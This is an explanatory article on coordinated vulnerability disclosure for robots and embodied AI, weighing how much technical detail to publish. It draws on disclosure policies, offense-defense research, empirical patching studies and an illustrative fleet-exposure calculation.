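# Publishing Security Flaws in Robots and Embodied AI: Who Gains from Disclosure, and When Withholding Detail Is Defensible

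## How do security researchers disclose a flaw, and what is different about a robot?

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not permit. Vulnerability disclosure means telling others about that weakness, first whoever can fix it and usually, later, the public. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, and a proof of concept is an exploit built to show that the vulnerability is real. Researchers and software companies have argued for decades over how much to publish and how soon. The argument now extends to embodied AI, meaning AI systems that sense and act in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, drone or vehicle.

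Disclosure is difficult because attackers and defenders read the same publications. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated disclosures since 1988. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* reduces the work to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what should I do with this knowledge, and who else needs to know what, and when? CERT/CC knows of no formula that minimises the harm.

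### The path of a report

The researcher finds the flaw. The manufacturer builds and maintains the robot, often from parts and software that other companies supply. An integrator fits it into a warehouse, hospital or production line, and the owner operates it. A national coordination centre, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the United States, passes reports along and steps in when a manufacturer does not answer. The attacker wants to use the flaw. Bystanders share a pavement or a hospital ward with the robot, and have no role in CERT/CC's scheme except as members of the public.

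Suppose a researcher discovers that a four-legged inspection robot obeys movement commands from any stranger within wireless range. She needs to have done the work on a robot she owns or has permission to use. The *ROS 2 Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* from Open Robotics, which is behind the widely used open-source robot software ROS 2, rules out tests on working robots without the owner's consent and gives human safety as the reason. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* from ANYbotics, which makes inspection robots, bars research on customers' machines and withdraws legal protection from anyone whose testing risks physically harming a living being.

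She then reports the flaw privately to the manufacturer. This starts the embargo, the period in which a reported flaw is kept from the public. Some manufacturers have no address for such reports. Open Robotics anticipates this problem with companies that are new to selling ROS-based products, and offers to help researchers find the right person. Where an address exists, the first reply should come quickly, normally within two business days at Open Robotics, and within three at ANYbotics.

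The manufacturer's engineers reproduce the flaw, rank it against their other work and develop a fix. If they cannot fix it soon, they look for a mitigation, such as a setting that blocks access to the vulnerable function. CISA and partner agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom advise manufacturers to let the researcher check the fix or mitigation (*Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, 2026). If the manufacturer does not respond, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as CISA. Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the agency may disclose the flaw as early as 45 days after it first tries to contact the manufacturer, with or without a patch.

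A flaw is normally published in an advisory, a public notice of which products are affected, how serious the flaw is and what users should do. The advisory carries a CVE identifier, the standard public reference number for a known vulnerability. CISA and its partners would also include the type of weakness, whether anyone is already exploiting it, and traces that could help an owner recognise an intrusion. An advisory can include all of this without explaining how to carry out the attack.

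Finally, the owner has to install the fix. In CERT/CC's sequence this comes after publication, so owners and attackers may learn of the flaw on the same day. But under CISA's procedure, staff may, where necessary, work with the manufacturer to give users time to obtain, test and apply a fix before the public learns of the flaw.

### Coordinated disclosure, full disclosure and the deadline

The researcher in this example practised coordinated disclosure, which means telling the manufacturer first and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. Full disclosure means publishing all technical detail, whether or not a fix exists. According to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, its supporters believe that customers who see the whole problem can defend themselves and demand action, and that other researchers can confirm the finding. Many people also speak of "responsible disclosure", but CERT/CC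 avoids the phrase. *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* explains that vendors use it to criticise researchers who publish before a patch is available, while researchers reply that slow repairs are irresponsible.

A manufacturer can also tell only its customers about a flaw. CERT/CC accepts that a public notice may be unnecessary if there are few users and the vendor reaches all of them. A robot with forty industrial customers could meet those conditions, but notifying only customers would still leave out everyone who works or walks near the machines.

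The 90-day disclosure deadline became common through Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used products for flaws. Its members had let vendors choose the disclosure date for over a decade, and Google Project Zero (2019) recalled that many flaws took more than six months to fix and some were never fixed. By early 2026 most of the industry had settled on 90 days, according to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), although CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a default of 45 days.

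Some organisations are now departing from that settlement. Project Zero used to hold back details for another 30 days after a timely fix, so that users could install it. In November 2026 it dropped the extra month, and its deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Anthropic, which reports flaws that its Claude models find, will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest from January 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Both organisations cite rediscovery, in which someone else independently finds the same flaw. AI models have made this more likely.

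Both also allow exceptions for products that are hard to repair. Anthropic will negotiate a schedule for hard-to-deploy software such as critical infrastructure, and Google Project Zero may grant extra time for hardware. A robot maker could plausibly ask for either, but should not expect much leeway. By July 2025, Project Zero had extended its deadline in ten of 2,103 cases. The longest was 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

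### The layers of a robot

A modern robot is a stack of parts from different suppliers, and how fast anyone can repair a flaw depends heavily on which part of the stack it is in. The arrangement below is typical, though products vary.

| Layer | What it does | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Motors and controllers | Turn commands into force and movement, and hold speed and force within limits | The manufacturer or its component supplier, sometimes only with a service visit or a new part |
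| Firmware | Starts the robot's circuit boards and runs their basic functions | The manufacturer writes it; the owner can install an update or decline it |
| Wireless set-up | Joins a new robot to a phone or a local network | The manufacturer, through firmware and the app; an owner can sometimes switch it off |
| Middleware such as ROS 2 | Carries messages between the programs for sensing, planning and movement | The open-source project repairs the common code; the manufacturer or integrator chooses the version and the settings |
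| Cloud account | Stores data and passes on remote commands and updates | The manufacturer, for all customers at once; the owner controls little beyond the password |
| Phone app | Lets the owner steer and configure the robot | The manufacturer, through an app store |
| AI model | Interprets images and instructions, and in some robots chooses the movements | Whoever trained it, often another company; the manufacturer can replace it or add checks around it |

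The AI layer increasingly includes vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements.

CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* contrasts cloud services and app-store software, whose providers can often get a fix to most customers quickly, with embedded devices, whose owners may wait a long time for new firmware or a physical replacement. Middleware falls between the two, and its fixes also have to wait for the companies that build on it. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, describes suppliers that have finished a patch that those companies have yet to include. The user's device stays vulnerable until it receives the update. A fix to ROS 2 may have to pass from the open-source project to the manufacturer, then to the integrator, then to the owner, and any of them can delay it.

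When the flaw is in the AI model, it may be unclear whom to tell. CERT/CC once issued a notice that doctored images can cause errors in image classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual method. Its staff then asked who should receive the report. The inventors of gradient descent had deployed nothing, and outsiders often cannot tell which products contain such a model.

The layers also affect one another. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 500 papers, describes how an error in perception carries through into reasoning, planning and movement. The flaw may therefore be several layers away from the movement that hurts someone, and a different company may be responsible for each layer.

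### What changes when the product can move

The most obvious difference is that a compromised robot can injure someone. People can often limit the damage from a stolen password afterwards, but nobody can reverse a crushed hand. Li and colleagues make the same point about attacks first studied on purely digital systems, which become far more serious when, for example, a vehicle acts on a misread image. Ordinary software can also cause physical harm, as in a hospital or a power station, but a robot is built to move, so an attacker who gains control of it can act on the physical world directly.

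Some of the people a flawed robot puts at risk never chose the product. Unlike its owner, a pedestrian beside a delivery robot has not accepted its terms, does not receive its update notices and cannot switch it off. Advisories are written for owners and administrators, and the usual defence of full disclosure, that informed users can protect themselves, does not apply to bystanders.

Robots also stay in use for a long time, industrial ones often for ten years or more. That may be longer than the manufacturer supports their software, and anyone can still read a published flaw during that time. Many industrial and medical robots carry a safety certification that covers one tested configuration. Changing safety-related software may require a new assessment, and an owner who alters the machine independently may lose the certification. The resulting delays in patching can be legitimate, since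 a hurried patch to a motor controller could injure someone even without an attacker. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* suggests 180 days for industrial control systems and embedded devices, double the usual figure.

A manufacturer may also put the same key or password into every unit, as the Chinese company Unitree did in several of its walking robots. This creates a fleet-wide flaw, meaning one that every unit of a product shares. An attacker can buy one robot, take as long as they need to break into it, and use what they find to get into all the others. Owners cannot replace the key themselves.

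The vendor that receives the report may also be unprepared. CERT/CC often encounters vendors that are skilled in safety engineering but have little experience with internet security. A robotics firm can easily be one of them. Its engineers know how to stop an arm when a sensor fails, but they may never have received a report from an outsider that the sensor's messages can be forged.

### Three gaps behind one phrase

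Disclosure asymmetry is the difference between what a publication lets attackers do and what it lets defenders do. People use the term for at least three separate gaps, which need different remedies.

When attackers understand a flaw that owners have never heard of, publishing it tends to help the defenders. Google Project Zero argues that attackers study patches and soon reconstruct the details even when everyone tries to keep them quiet, while defenders rarely have time for the same analysis. If so, withholding detail would mostly keep it from defenders. The argument is weaker where there is no patch to study, which may well be the case with a robot.

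Attackers and owners also differ in how easily they can act on a published flaw. Someone who learns how to command the inspection robot may need only a laptop and a place to stand nearby. Its owner can read and understand the same article but still depend on the manufacturer for new firmware. More explanation does not help the owner act, but a mitigation does if the owner can carry it out, such as switching off a radio or keeping people out of the robot's reach.

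The exposure window is the time during which attackers know about a flaw and devices remain unprotected. An embargo can shorten this window if the manufacturer uses the delay to prepare a fix and nobody else finds the flaw meanwhile. Project Zero now assumes, as a rough model, that attackers can turn a patch into an exploit instantly. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that the security analyst Himanshu Anand, in a test with the web framework React, used a language model to turn a published patch into a working exploit in half an hour. React is very different from the software in a robot's motor controller, but the cloud accounts and apps around robots rely on ordinary web software.

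### From a notice to a working exploit

"Publishing a flaw" can mean anything from one line in a table to a finished attack program. The list below ranks the possible contents of a report by how much work each leaves for an attacker.

1. A notice that a flaw exists. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page lists only the company, the product, the date of the report and the deadline.
2. The class of the flaw and its consequence: "a missing identity check lets a person nearby take control of movement".
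3. The contents of an advisory, with affected versions, severity, fixes and mitigations.
4. A technical explanation of the cause, which identifies the faulty component and why it fails, but not how to trigger the failure.
5. Instructions for reproducing the flaw, including any exact commands, keys, passwords or attack prompts.
6. A proof of concept that carries out those instructions, perhaps with a harmless effect on a test machine.
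7. A working exploit that takes an attacker reliably from first contact to control of the robot.

Operational detail is information that lets readers carry out an attack without working out missing steps themselves. It usually begins at level 5, but this depends on how much is left for the reader to do. Project Zero's proofs of concept are at level 6, yet the team maintains that almost none are ready for use in an attack, because each typically covers only one step of a longer one. It also notes that attackers prefer published flaws that need little further work, such as design or logic errors. The inspection robot's missing identity check is an error of this kind, and it is so simple that a careful explanation at level 4 might already be operational. Where every unit shares one password, the password alone is operational detail.

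CERT/CC uses "limited disclosure" to mean telling users enough to protect themselves while withholding the proof of concept or other technical details. On this scale, limited disclosure stops at level 3 or 4, while full disclosure typically goes to level 6. The practice dates back to at least 2000, when CERT/CC introduced its 45-day rule but still refused to publish exploits, according to Government Technology.

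The scale applies to what the public receives. A manufacturer needs more. ANYbotics, for example, asks researchers to send an encrypted message with a detailed description of the problem and the steps to reproduce it.

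## When does a published detail help attackers more than defenders?

Suppose the maker of the inspection robot has had its 90 days to fix the flaw, and the researcher is ready to publish. She can release an advisory with or without the steps that reproduce the attack. The steps would help some attackers and some defenders. Most of the theory about which side gains more comes from work on ordinary software, and its assumptions hold for only some layers of a robot.

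Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list in detail the factors that affect whether publishing a piece of knowledge does more to enable misuse or to prevent it. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and both OpenAI and its critics borrowed their reasoning from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether that reasoning holds outside software. They consider only deliberate misuse and leave out scientific progress and the other benefits of openness, so a finding that publication harms security does not settle whether to publish.

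### What attackers gain

Publication changes little if attackers would have had the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers may find the flaw themselves or hear of it from one another. Finding it independently is easier with a robot that anyone can buy and take apart than with one that the maker leases to forty industrial customers. Even if an intelligence service has already found the flaw, publication can equip many people who never would have, so its effect should not be judged by what the most capable attacker knows.

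Researchers sometimes also defend publishing a detail by saying that another team will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe give this argument no weight, because every team could make it and then everyone would publish. They think researchers should instead follow the rule they would want the whole field to follow. That is good advice for a conference or company writing a policy, but it is harder to accept for a researcher who knows that a rival's paper with the same steps comes out next week, since withholding them would protect nobody.

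Attackers must also be able to use what is published, which depends on whether they find and understand it and on how much of the attack it contains. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others leave months of work to do and expensive equipment to obtain. Defensive knowledge can also help attackers, for example when a published detection method shows them what to avoid.

The people who gain most from a published detail are skilled enough to use it but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in it depends on what the researcher releases. A technical explanation mainly helps people who could almost have found the flaw themselves. Finished code adds little for them, because they could have written it from the explanation, but it helps people with hardly any skill, who are probably more numerous.

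The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, uses a more general term for the problem, "information hazard", which he defines as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as a robot's shared password. An idea hazard can arise from a general idea alone, since a competent attacker who learns only that strangers can steer a certain robot will know where to look. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to information that is already public, so publicizing an old robot flaw in a prominent place can carry some risk. Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it will infer that the secret is valuable. He catalogues these hazards without weighing them against the benefits of information.

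### What defenders gain

Shevlane and Dafoe apply the same tests to defenders, who may also already know the information or be unable to use it. They distinguish two ways a publication can help defenders, by giving them an insight for building a defence and by alerting them to a problem. An alert is valuable when owners don't know their robots are vulnerable, but they can learn this from an advisory as well as from an exploit, and the manufacturer has already received the attack steps in private. The case for publishing operational detail therefore depends on whether anyone else needs it to build or check a defence, such as an integrator writing a rule to detect the attack, a researcher testing whether the fix works, or the maker of a similar robot.

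The benefit also grows with the number of people who will work on a fix. A flaw in ROS 2 can attract outside programmers who contribute a repair. But if only the manufacturer can change a motor controller's firmware, outsiders add very little, however many are interested.

Some weaknesses have no good solution. Shevlane and Dafoe would ask whether a superficial change can remove the weakness or whether it is fundamental to the system, and whether detecting the attack is enough to stop or deter it. A missing identity check can in principle be repaired, but when a robot must accept an emergency command from any bystander, the weakness is also a safety function.

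Finally, a fix has to reach the devices. A website owner can change the code once for everybody, but other fixes require many people to act, and they will accept a software update more readily than a hardware replacement. This may be the deciding factor for the inspection robot.

### Why the lessons of software do not carry over automatically

Nearly all of these factors favor publishing software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe note that vendors can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch removes the flaw completely, and that it spreads over the internet, often without the user doing anything. Attackers also have a good chance of finding software flaws on their own. Together these conditions make a reasonable case for publishing once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch, but where they don't hold, publishing needs a separate argument.

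Their example of failure is a lock system, used in many large buildings, in which one master key opens every door. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to derive the master key from an ordinary key to a single door. Blaze acknowledged that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of giving up master keys, and building managers around the world would have had to change their locks by hand. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible, judging it by the norms of their own trade, while Blaze had followed those of computer security.

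A robot with a fleet-wide key is open to much the same attack, but unlike a lock's maker, the robot's maker may be able to send out new keys remotely. If it can, and owners accept the update, the flaw can be fixed like a software bug. Otherwise, each robot has to be fixed individually, like the locks in a building.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which nobody can patch. That reason hardly applies to an unprotected command channel on a robot, which is an ordinary programming error in a machine that is hard to update. The factors they weigh therefore apply to robots better than their conclusion does. A flaw in the robot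 maker's cloud account is close to the software flaws whose disclosure helps defenders, while a flaw in the motor controller may be closer to a flaw in a physical lock, which is hard to fix once installed.

### Secrecy against one attack and against many

Computer scientists say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say loose lips sink ships. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2001) explains this disagreement with the example of a pit covered in leaves. A trespasser may well fall into it the first time, but anyone who survives will walk around it afterwards and can tell others where it is.

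Secrecy protects a defender best against a first attack. It becomes less useful as attackers make more attempts, learn more from each one, and share what they learn. Swire argues that these three factors reduce to how closely each attack resembles a first attack. Secrecy does little for firewalls, mass-market software and encryption because people can attack them repeatedly with little effort and share what they learn. It does more for a hidden camera because intruders can pass it many times without learning that it is there.

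A published detail also helps attackers less when defenders can change the defence. If a defender fills in the old pits each night and digs new ones, yesterday's map is useless and every attack is a first attack again. Changing passwords regularly does the same for a computer. Swire suggests shipping software in many slightly different versions, so that an attack on one copy fails on the next. When a whole fleet of robots shares one key, every attack after the first is a repetition. If owners cannot change that key, then once published it stays useful to attackers for the life of the robot.

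When Swire posted a later version of the paper to a mailing list for security researchers, not all of them were persuaded. Aitel (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, objected that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary and never needs more than one copy. Swire replied that this does not hold when the software runs on someone else's system. Both points apply to robots. The maker of a robot that anyone can buy cannot expect its design to stay secret. But an attacker may get only one chance at a particular robot in a guarded refinery, without knowing its patrol times or how it connects to the site's network. A researcher who worked at that refinery therefore has good reason never to publish the site's details, even if she publishes everything about the product.

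Barry Fitzgerald, another reader on the list, thought that Swire had exaggerated the conflict. He pointed out that open-source advocates want disclosure of programs that people receive, whereas military secrets mostly concern equipment that outsiders cannot own (see Swire's reply to the exchange, *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, 2004). On that view, a buyer's claim to know how a robot can fail is stronger than a stranger's claim to know how a particular hospital has installed it.

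Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* outlines Swire's 2004 article, which sorts disclosures into four cases by how much they help attackers and defenders. The robot examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from Swire.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: the robot has a wireless connection, as its brochure says | Open source: a cloud flaw that the maker has already repaired, and that other makers can learn from |
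| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: a shared password in robots that nobody can update | Information sharing: a flaw that attackers can use today and owners can block today |

According to Cybersecurity Wiki, disclosure helps defenders more when a product has many independent users, when nobody can warn only the friendly ones, and when no chain of command can put the defence in place. Household robots sold through shops meet all three conditions, but a fleet that one company operates on its own sites meets none, so telling that company privately may do as much good as a public notice.

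Swire's early draft also gives some evidence for leaving out the last steps. Network security experts told him in interviews that knowledge of an attack often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers follow a script, and if a step fails, they don't know why. Swire concluded that there is often time to prepare a patch before announcing a flaw, and that a researcher can describe the problem abstractly enough to inform professionals without giving attackers the script. This argument is weaker now that a language model can help an attacker with the failed step. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, expected AI to benefit attackers more than defenders in the short term.

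### What happened after software flaws became public

Supporters of disclosure say it forces vendors to act. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, using combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster. They responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, which the researchers suggest may be due to CERT/CC's better lines of communication. If so, a competent private coordinator also speeds up repairs.

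Estimates of how publicity affects patching have to allow for the severity of the flaws, because a simple comparison of public and private reports can make publicity seem to delay patches. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted data that Arora and colleagues had collected for 2001 to 2003, and found that publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched for longer than those that only the vendor knew about. The likely reason is that researchers tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors repaired those first.

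Even the adjusted estimate doesn't show the inspection robot's researcher what an exploit would add to an advisory, because Arora and colleagues measured the effect of making a flaw public at all. A vendor that fears embarrassment may react to the advisory alone.

Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws that had limited disclosure. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to their summary for LSE Business Review. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), they report that full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack, spread attacks faster and exposed a larger share of the firms to them. The effect was stronger when many other flaws were coming out, perhaps because attackers prefer to strike when security staff are busy.

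The total number of attacks, however, was about the same under both policies. Under full disclosure, attacks started and ended earlier. Mitra and Ransbotham infer that firms deployed countermeasures sooner, which made the attacks unprofitable, but they don't call either policy better. Their data come from companies with monitoring equipment and staff to run it. If a robot's owner has to wait for the manufacturer to provide a fix, full disclosure could make attacks start earlier without making them end earlier.

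In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras searched records of files on 11 million computers for programs that had exploited flaws before anyone disclosed them. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. Some attackers evidently knew about the flaws for most of a year, but far more joined in once the flaws were public. It is unclear from this increase how much of the damage came from operational detail, because disclosure usually also gives attackers an advisory and a patch to study.

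### An illustration with 10,000 robots

Neither Swire nor Shevlane and Dafoe put numbers on their factors. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called Swire's model "semi-mathematical" because its variables are only high or low. A small calculation, using figures invented for illustration, helps show how the factors combine.

Suppose a fleet of 10,000 robots shares a flaw. The fleet's exposure is measured in device-days, each equal to one robot left unprotected for one day. The manufacturer releases a fix on the day of the advisory, and every 90 days half of the owners who still lack the fix install it. After *t* days, 10,000 × ½^(*t*/90) robots are unprotected. The fleet's total exposure over time is therefore 10,000 × 90 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.3 million device-days.

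If publishing full detail alarms owners enough that, in each 60-day period, half of those who haven't yet installed the fix do so, exposure falls to 10,000 × 60 ÷ ln 2, or about 0.87 million device-days.

| Situation | Exposure in device-days |
|---|---|
| Half of the remaining owners install the fix every 90 days | About 1.3 million |
| Full detail shortens this to 60 days | About 0.87 million |
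| The maker repairs a cloud flaw before publication | Near zero |
| No fix for five years | About 18 million |

The expected number of attacks is the exposure multiplied by the attack rate per device-day. At one attack per 100,000 device-days, there would be about 13 attacks on the fleet with the advisory alone. Full detail would reduce this to about nine if the attack rate stayed the same, but raise it to about 17 if the rate doubled. The break-even point, whatever the fleet's size, is 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5, so full detail reduces expected attacks only if it raises the attack rate by less than half.

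Shevlane and Dafoe's factors affect both parts of the calculation. What attackers already know and can use determines how much publication raises the attack rate, while the existence of a fix and the cost of distributing it determine the number of vulnerable device-days. If attackers already have a working method, publication will hardly raise the rate, so it is worthwhile even if it only modestly increases installation of the fix. Mitra and Ransbotham found earlier attacks but an unchanged total, which is roughly what the calculation gives at break-even.

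The threshold depends heavily on how many owners never update. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 robots stay unpatched for five years whatever anyone publishes, and the other 8,000 follow the same pattern as before. Exposure is then about 4.7 million device-days with the advisory alone and 4.3 million with full detail, and the 2,000 unpatched robots account for most of it in both cases. Publishing full detail now helps defenders on balance only if it raises the attack rate by less than about 8%.

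Almost nothing remains to be attacked through the cloud flaw, so the researcher can explain it fully at little risk. With no fix, the fleet accumulates about 18 million device-days of exposure over five years, and any rise in the attack rate only adds harm unless owners can protect themselves. If half of them could switch off the vulnerable radio immediately, exposure would fall to about 9 million device-days, but an advisory can tell them to do that without operational detail. Publishing that detail helps defenders only if it persuades additional owners to act or leads to a protective measure that nobody could have devised without it. The 90-day and 60-day figures are not estimates, and how owners of real robots behave would have to be measured.

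### What the sum leaves out

The calculation starts when a fix exists, so it leaves out any benefit from publication pushing a careless manufacturer to produce one. Before the fix, all 10,000 robots are unprotected, so each day saved removes 10,000 device-days, provided that attackers know about the flaw. If a robot maker reacted to publicity as the software vendors studied by Arora and colleagues did, the fix would arrive 29 days sooner and remove 290,000 device-days, about two thirds of what the faster installation saved.

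The same embarrassment may speed up a robot maker's patch by fewer days, however. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues relate the timing of patches to each vendor's cost structure in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*. A patch costs more when it requires a new safety assessment.

Deterrence could also improve the manufacturer's next product. In the case where full detail doubles the attack rate, the additional attacks are equivalent to about 430,000 device-days at the old rate, a third of the original 1.3 million. If the next model also sells 10,000 units and would otherwise have a similar flaw, publication breaks even when it raises the chance of avoiding that flaw by 33 percentage points, for example from 20% to 53%. That is a lot to expect from one publication. But a manufacturer that has ignored several advisories might need that much pressure to change,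 and in its case the deterrent effect could justify publishing more detail.

Publication can also raise or lower exposure in other products. A second company might have 5,000 robots with the same weakness, unknown to anyone. Once the researcher publishes the details, attackers may try them on these robots too. If the company releases a fix and the robots' owners install it at the 90-day pace, publication adds about 0.65 million device-days of exposure. Without a fix, it adds about 9 million over five years. But if attackers were about to find the weakness anyway, publication reduces exposure by letting the company repair it sooner. By Swire's economic argument, a manufacturer that decides alone has little reason to count benefits to other firms' customers, and the same is true of their losses. A researcher can make a reduction in exposure more likely by telling the makers of similar robots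 before she publishes.

The sum also counts a patched robot as safe. The paper *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* recounts an argument by the security engineer Ross Anderson that a large number of obscure flaws favours the attacker, who needs to find only one while the defender must find them all. If the inspection robot has fifty other flaws of the same seriousness, fixing this one may only lead attackers to use another. The saving in device-days is then smaller than calculated, and the sum overstates the case for accepting more attacks now in exchange for faster patching.

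Counting device-days also treats a robot in a locked cage the same as one in a hospital ward, though they aren't equally dangerous. Shevlane and Dafoe note that greater potential harm magnifies the effect of disclosure in both directions, so the ward deserves more weight whether publication helps or hurts. Counting attacks can also mislead. Mitra and Ransbotham found the same total under both policies, but full disclosure spread the attacks over more firms. That spread matters for robots that move among people because the first successful attack at each site may injure someone, whereas a company can block its hundredth attack as routinely as its tenth.

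## How much can attackers find out without the publication?

Keeping a flaw secret protects robots only until an attacker finds it independently. If an attacker discovers the inspection robot's missing identity check a month after the researcher did, her silence protected the fleet for only that month. The best-known estimates of how often such rediscovery happens date from before AI models could look for flaws.

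If the fleet of 10,000 robots goes without a fix for five years, publication exposes it to about 18 million device-days of possible attack. The table gives the share of this exposure that withholding publication prevents, assuming that attackers are equally likely to find the flaw on any given day and that one attacker's discovery does as much harm as publication. The second assumption overstates the harm from a lone attacker's discovery, because that attacker may tell nobody.

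| Average wait before an attacker finds the flaw | Device-days that silence prevents in five years | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | About 13 million | 71% |
| 1 year | About 3.6 million | 20% |
| 1 month | About 0.3 million | 2% |

### Estimates from before AI

The 6.9 years in the top row is the average life of a secret flaw in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart (2017). They obtained records of more than 200 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, for flaws that had no public fix when the exploits' owners acquired them. They checked how many of those flaws other people had found and made public. The median share was 0.87% over 90 days and 5.76% over a year, and it reached 40% over the full 14 years. At those rates, a researcher who kept a flaw quiet for the now customary 90 days faced less than a 1% chance that someone else would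 publish it.

Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if the second finder made it public. They would have missed a rediscovery by a criminal group that kept the flaw secret, so the true rate was probably higher by an unknown amount.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted duplicate reports among more than 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the OpenSSL encryption library. They found that 12.7% of the flaws had been reported by at least two separate parties, with rates ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. An earlier version gave higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, but many of the apparent duplicates in Chrome turned out to come from Google's own automated testing or from one person reporting twice.

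Rediscoveries also came in clusters. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% happened within a month of the first report. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years before two teams found it within days of each other. If that pattern is general, the first weeks of an embargo are the most dangerous, and a flaw that nobody else reports in those weeks may stay secret for a long time.

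Ablon and Bogart suspected that overlap was low partly because people who collect exploits and people who publish flaws look for different flaws and use different techniques. That explanation is weaker now that many people use the same few AI models to search the same code.

### Duplicate reports in 2026

Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained in May 2026 of "enormous duplication" on its security mailing list because people were finding the same things with the same tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). Himanshu Anand, the analyst who turned a React patch into an exploit in half an hour, reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. The Decoder also reports that a researcher negotiated a five-day embargo with Linux distributors, but outsiders who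 had independently found the same class of flaw published it within hours, before any distributor had a patch.

Some software maintainers have begun to change their disclosure rules. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* reports that Willy Tarreau, who maintains the traffic-management program HAProxy, calls embargoes "pointless for vulnerabilities found by widely available tools". Under the Linux kernel's *Security bugs* policy, researchers may report a flaw on a public list if anyone could find it with a common scanning tool. Another version, *security bugs*, tells researchers to treat every flaw they found with AI assistance as public. The kernel's security team has received reports of such flaws from several researchers at once, often on the same day. The team still asks researchers not to publish a reproducer, the program or steps that trigger the flaw.

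The closest figure to a current rate comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives security researchers access to its strongest models. In early November 2026, 1,654 of the 7,349 entries in its public ledger (22.5%) were duplicates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. That share is nearly double the overall rate Herr and colleagues found, but it is unclear what Anthropic counts as a duplicate. If it includes flaws that the project's own models found twice, the figure has the same defect Herr and colleagues had to remove from theirs.

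Most of these cases concern popular open-source programs, which anyone can download and scan, whereas a robot's firmware is often harder to obtain. The cases also involve people who reported what they found. Anand asks how many others find a flaw and stay quiet, but nobody has a figure.

### Which flaws do others find again?

AI models find some kinds of flaw repeatedly and others hardly ever. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave ten cheap AI models the source code of eight projects containing 95 flaws that an AI system had already discovered. Five of the models had open weights, so anyone can download and run them. The best single model found 65 of the 95 flaws in four attempts, and all ten together found 85. Twelve scans split among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66.

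The models had considerable help, because Simecek and colleagues told them which files to examine. The researchers work for AISLE, which develops the AI system that originally found the flaws. The differences between programming languages are more informative than the totals. The typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript, which is used for web pages and web services, but only 31% of those in C, which is used for operating systems and most firmware.

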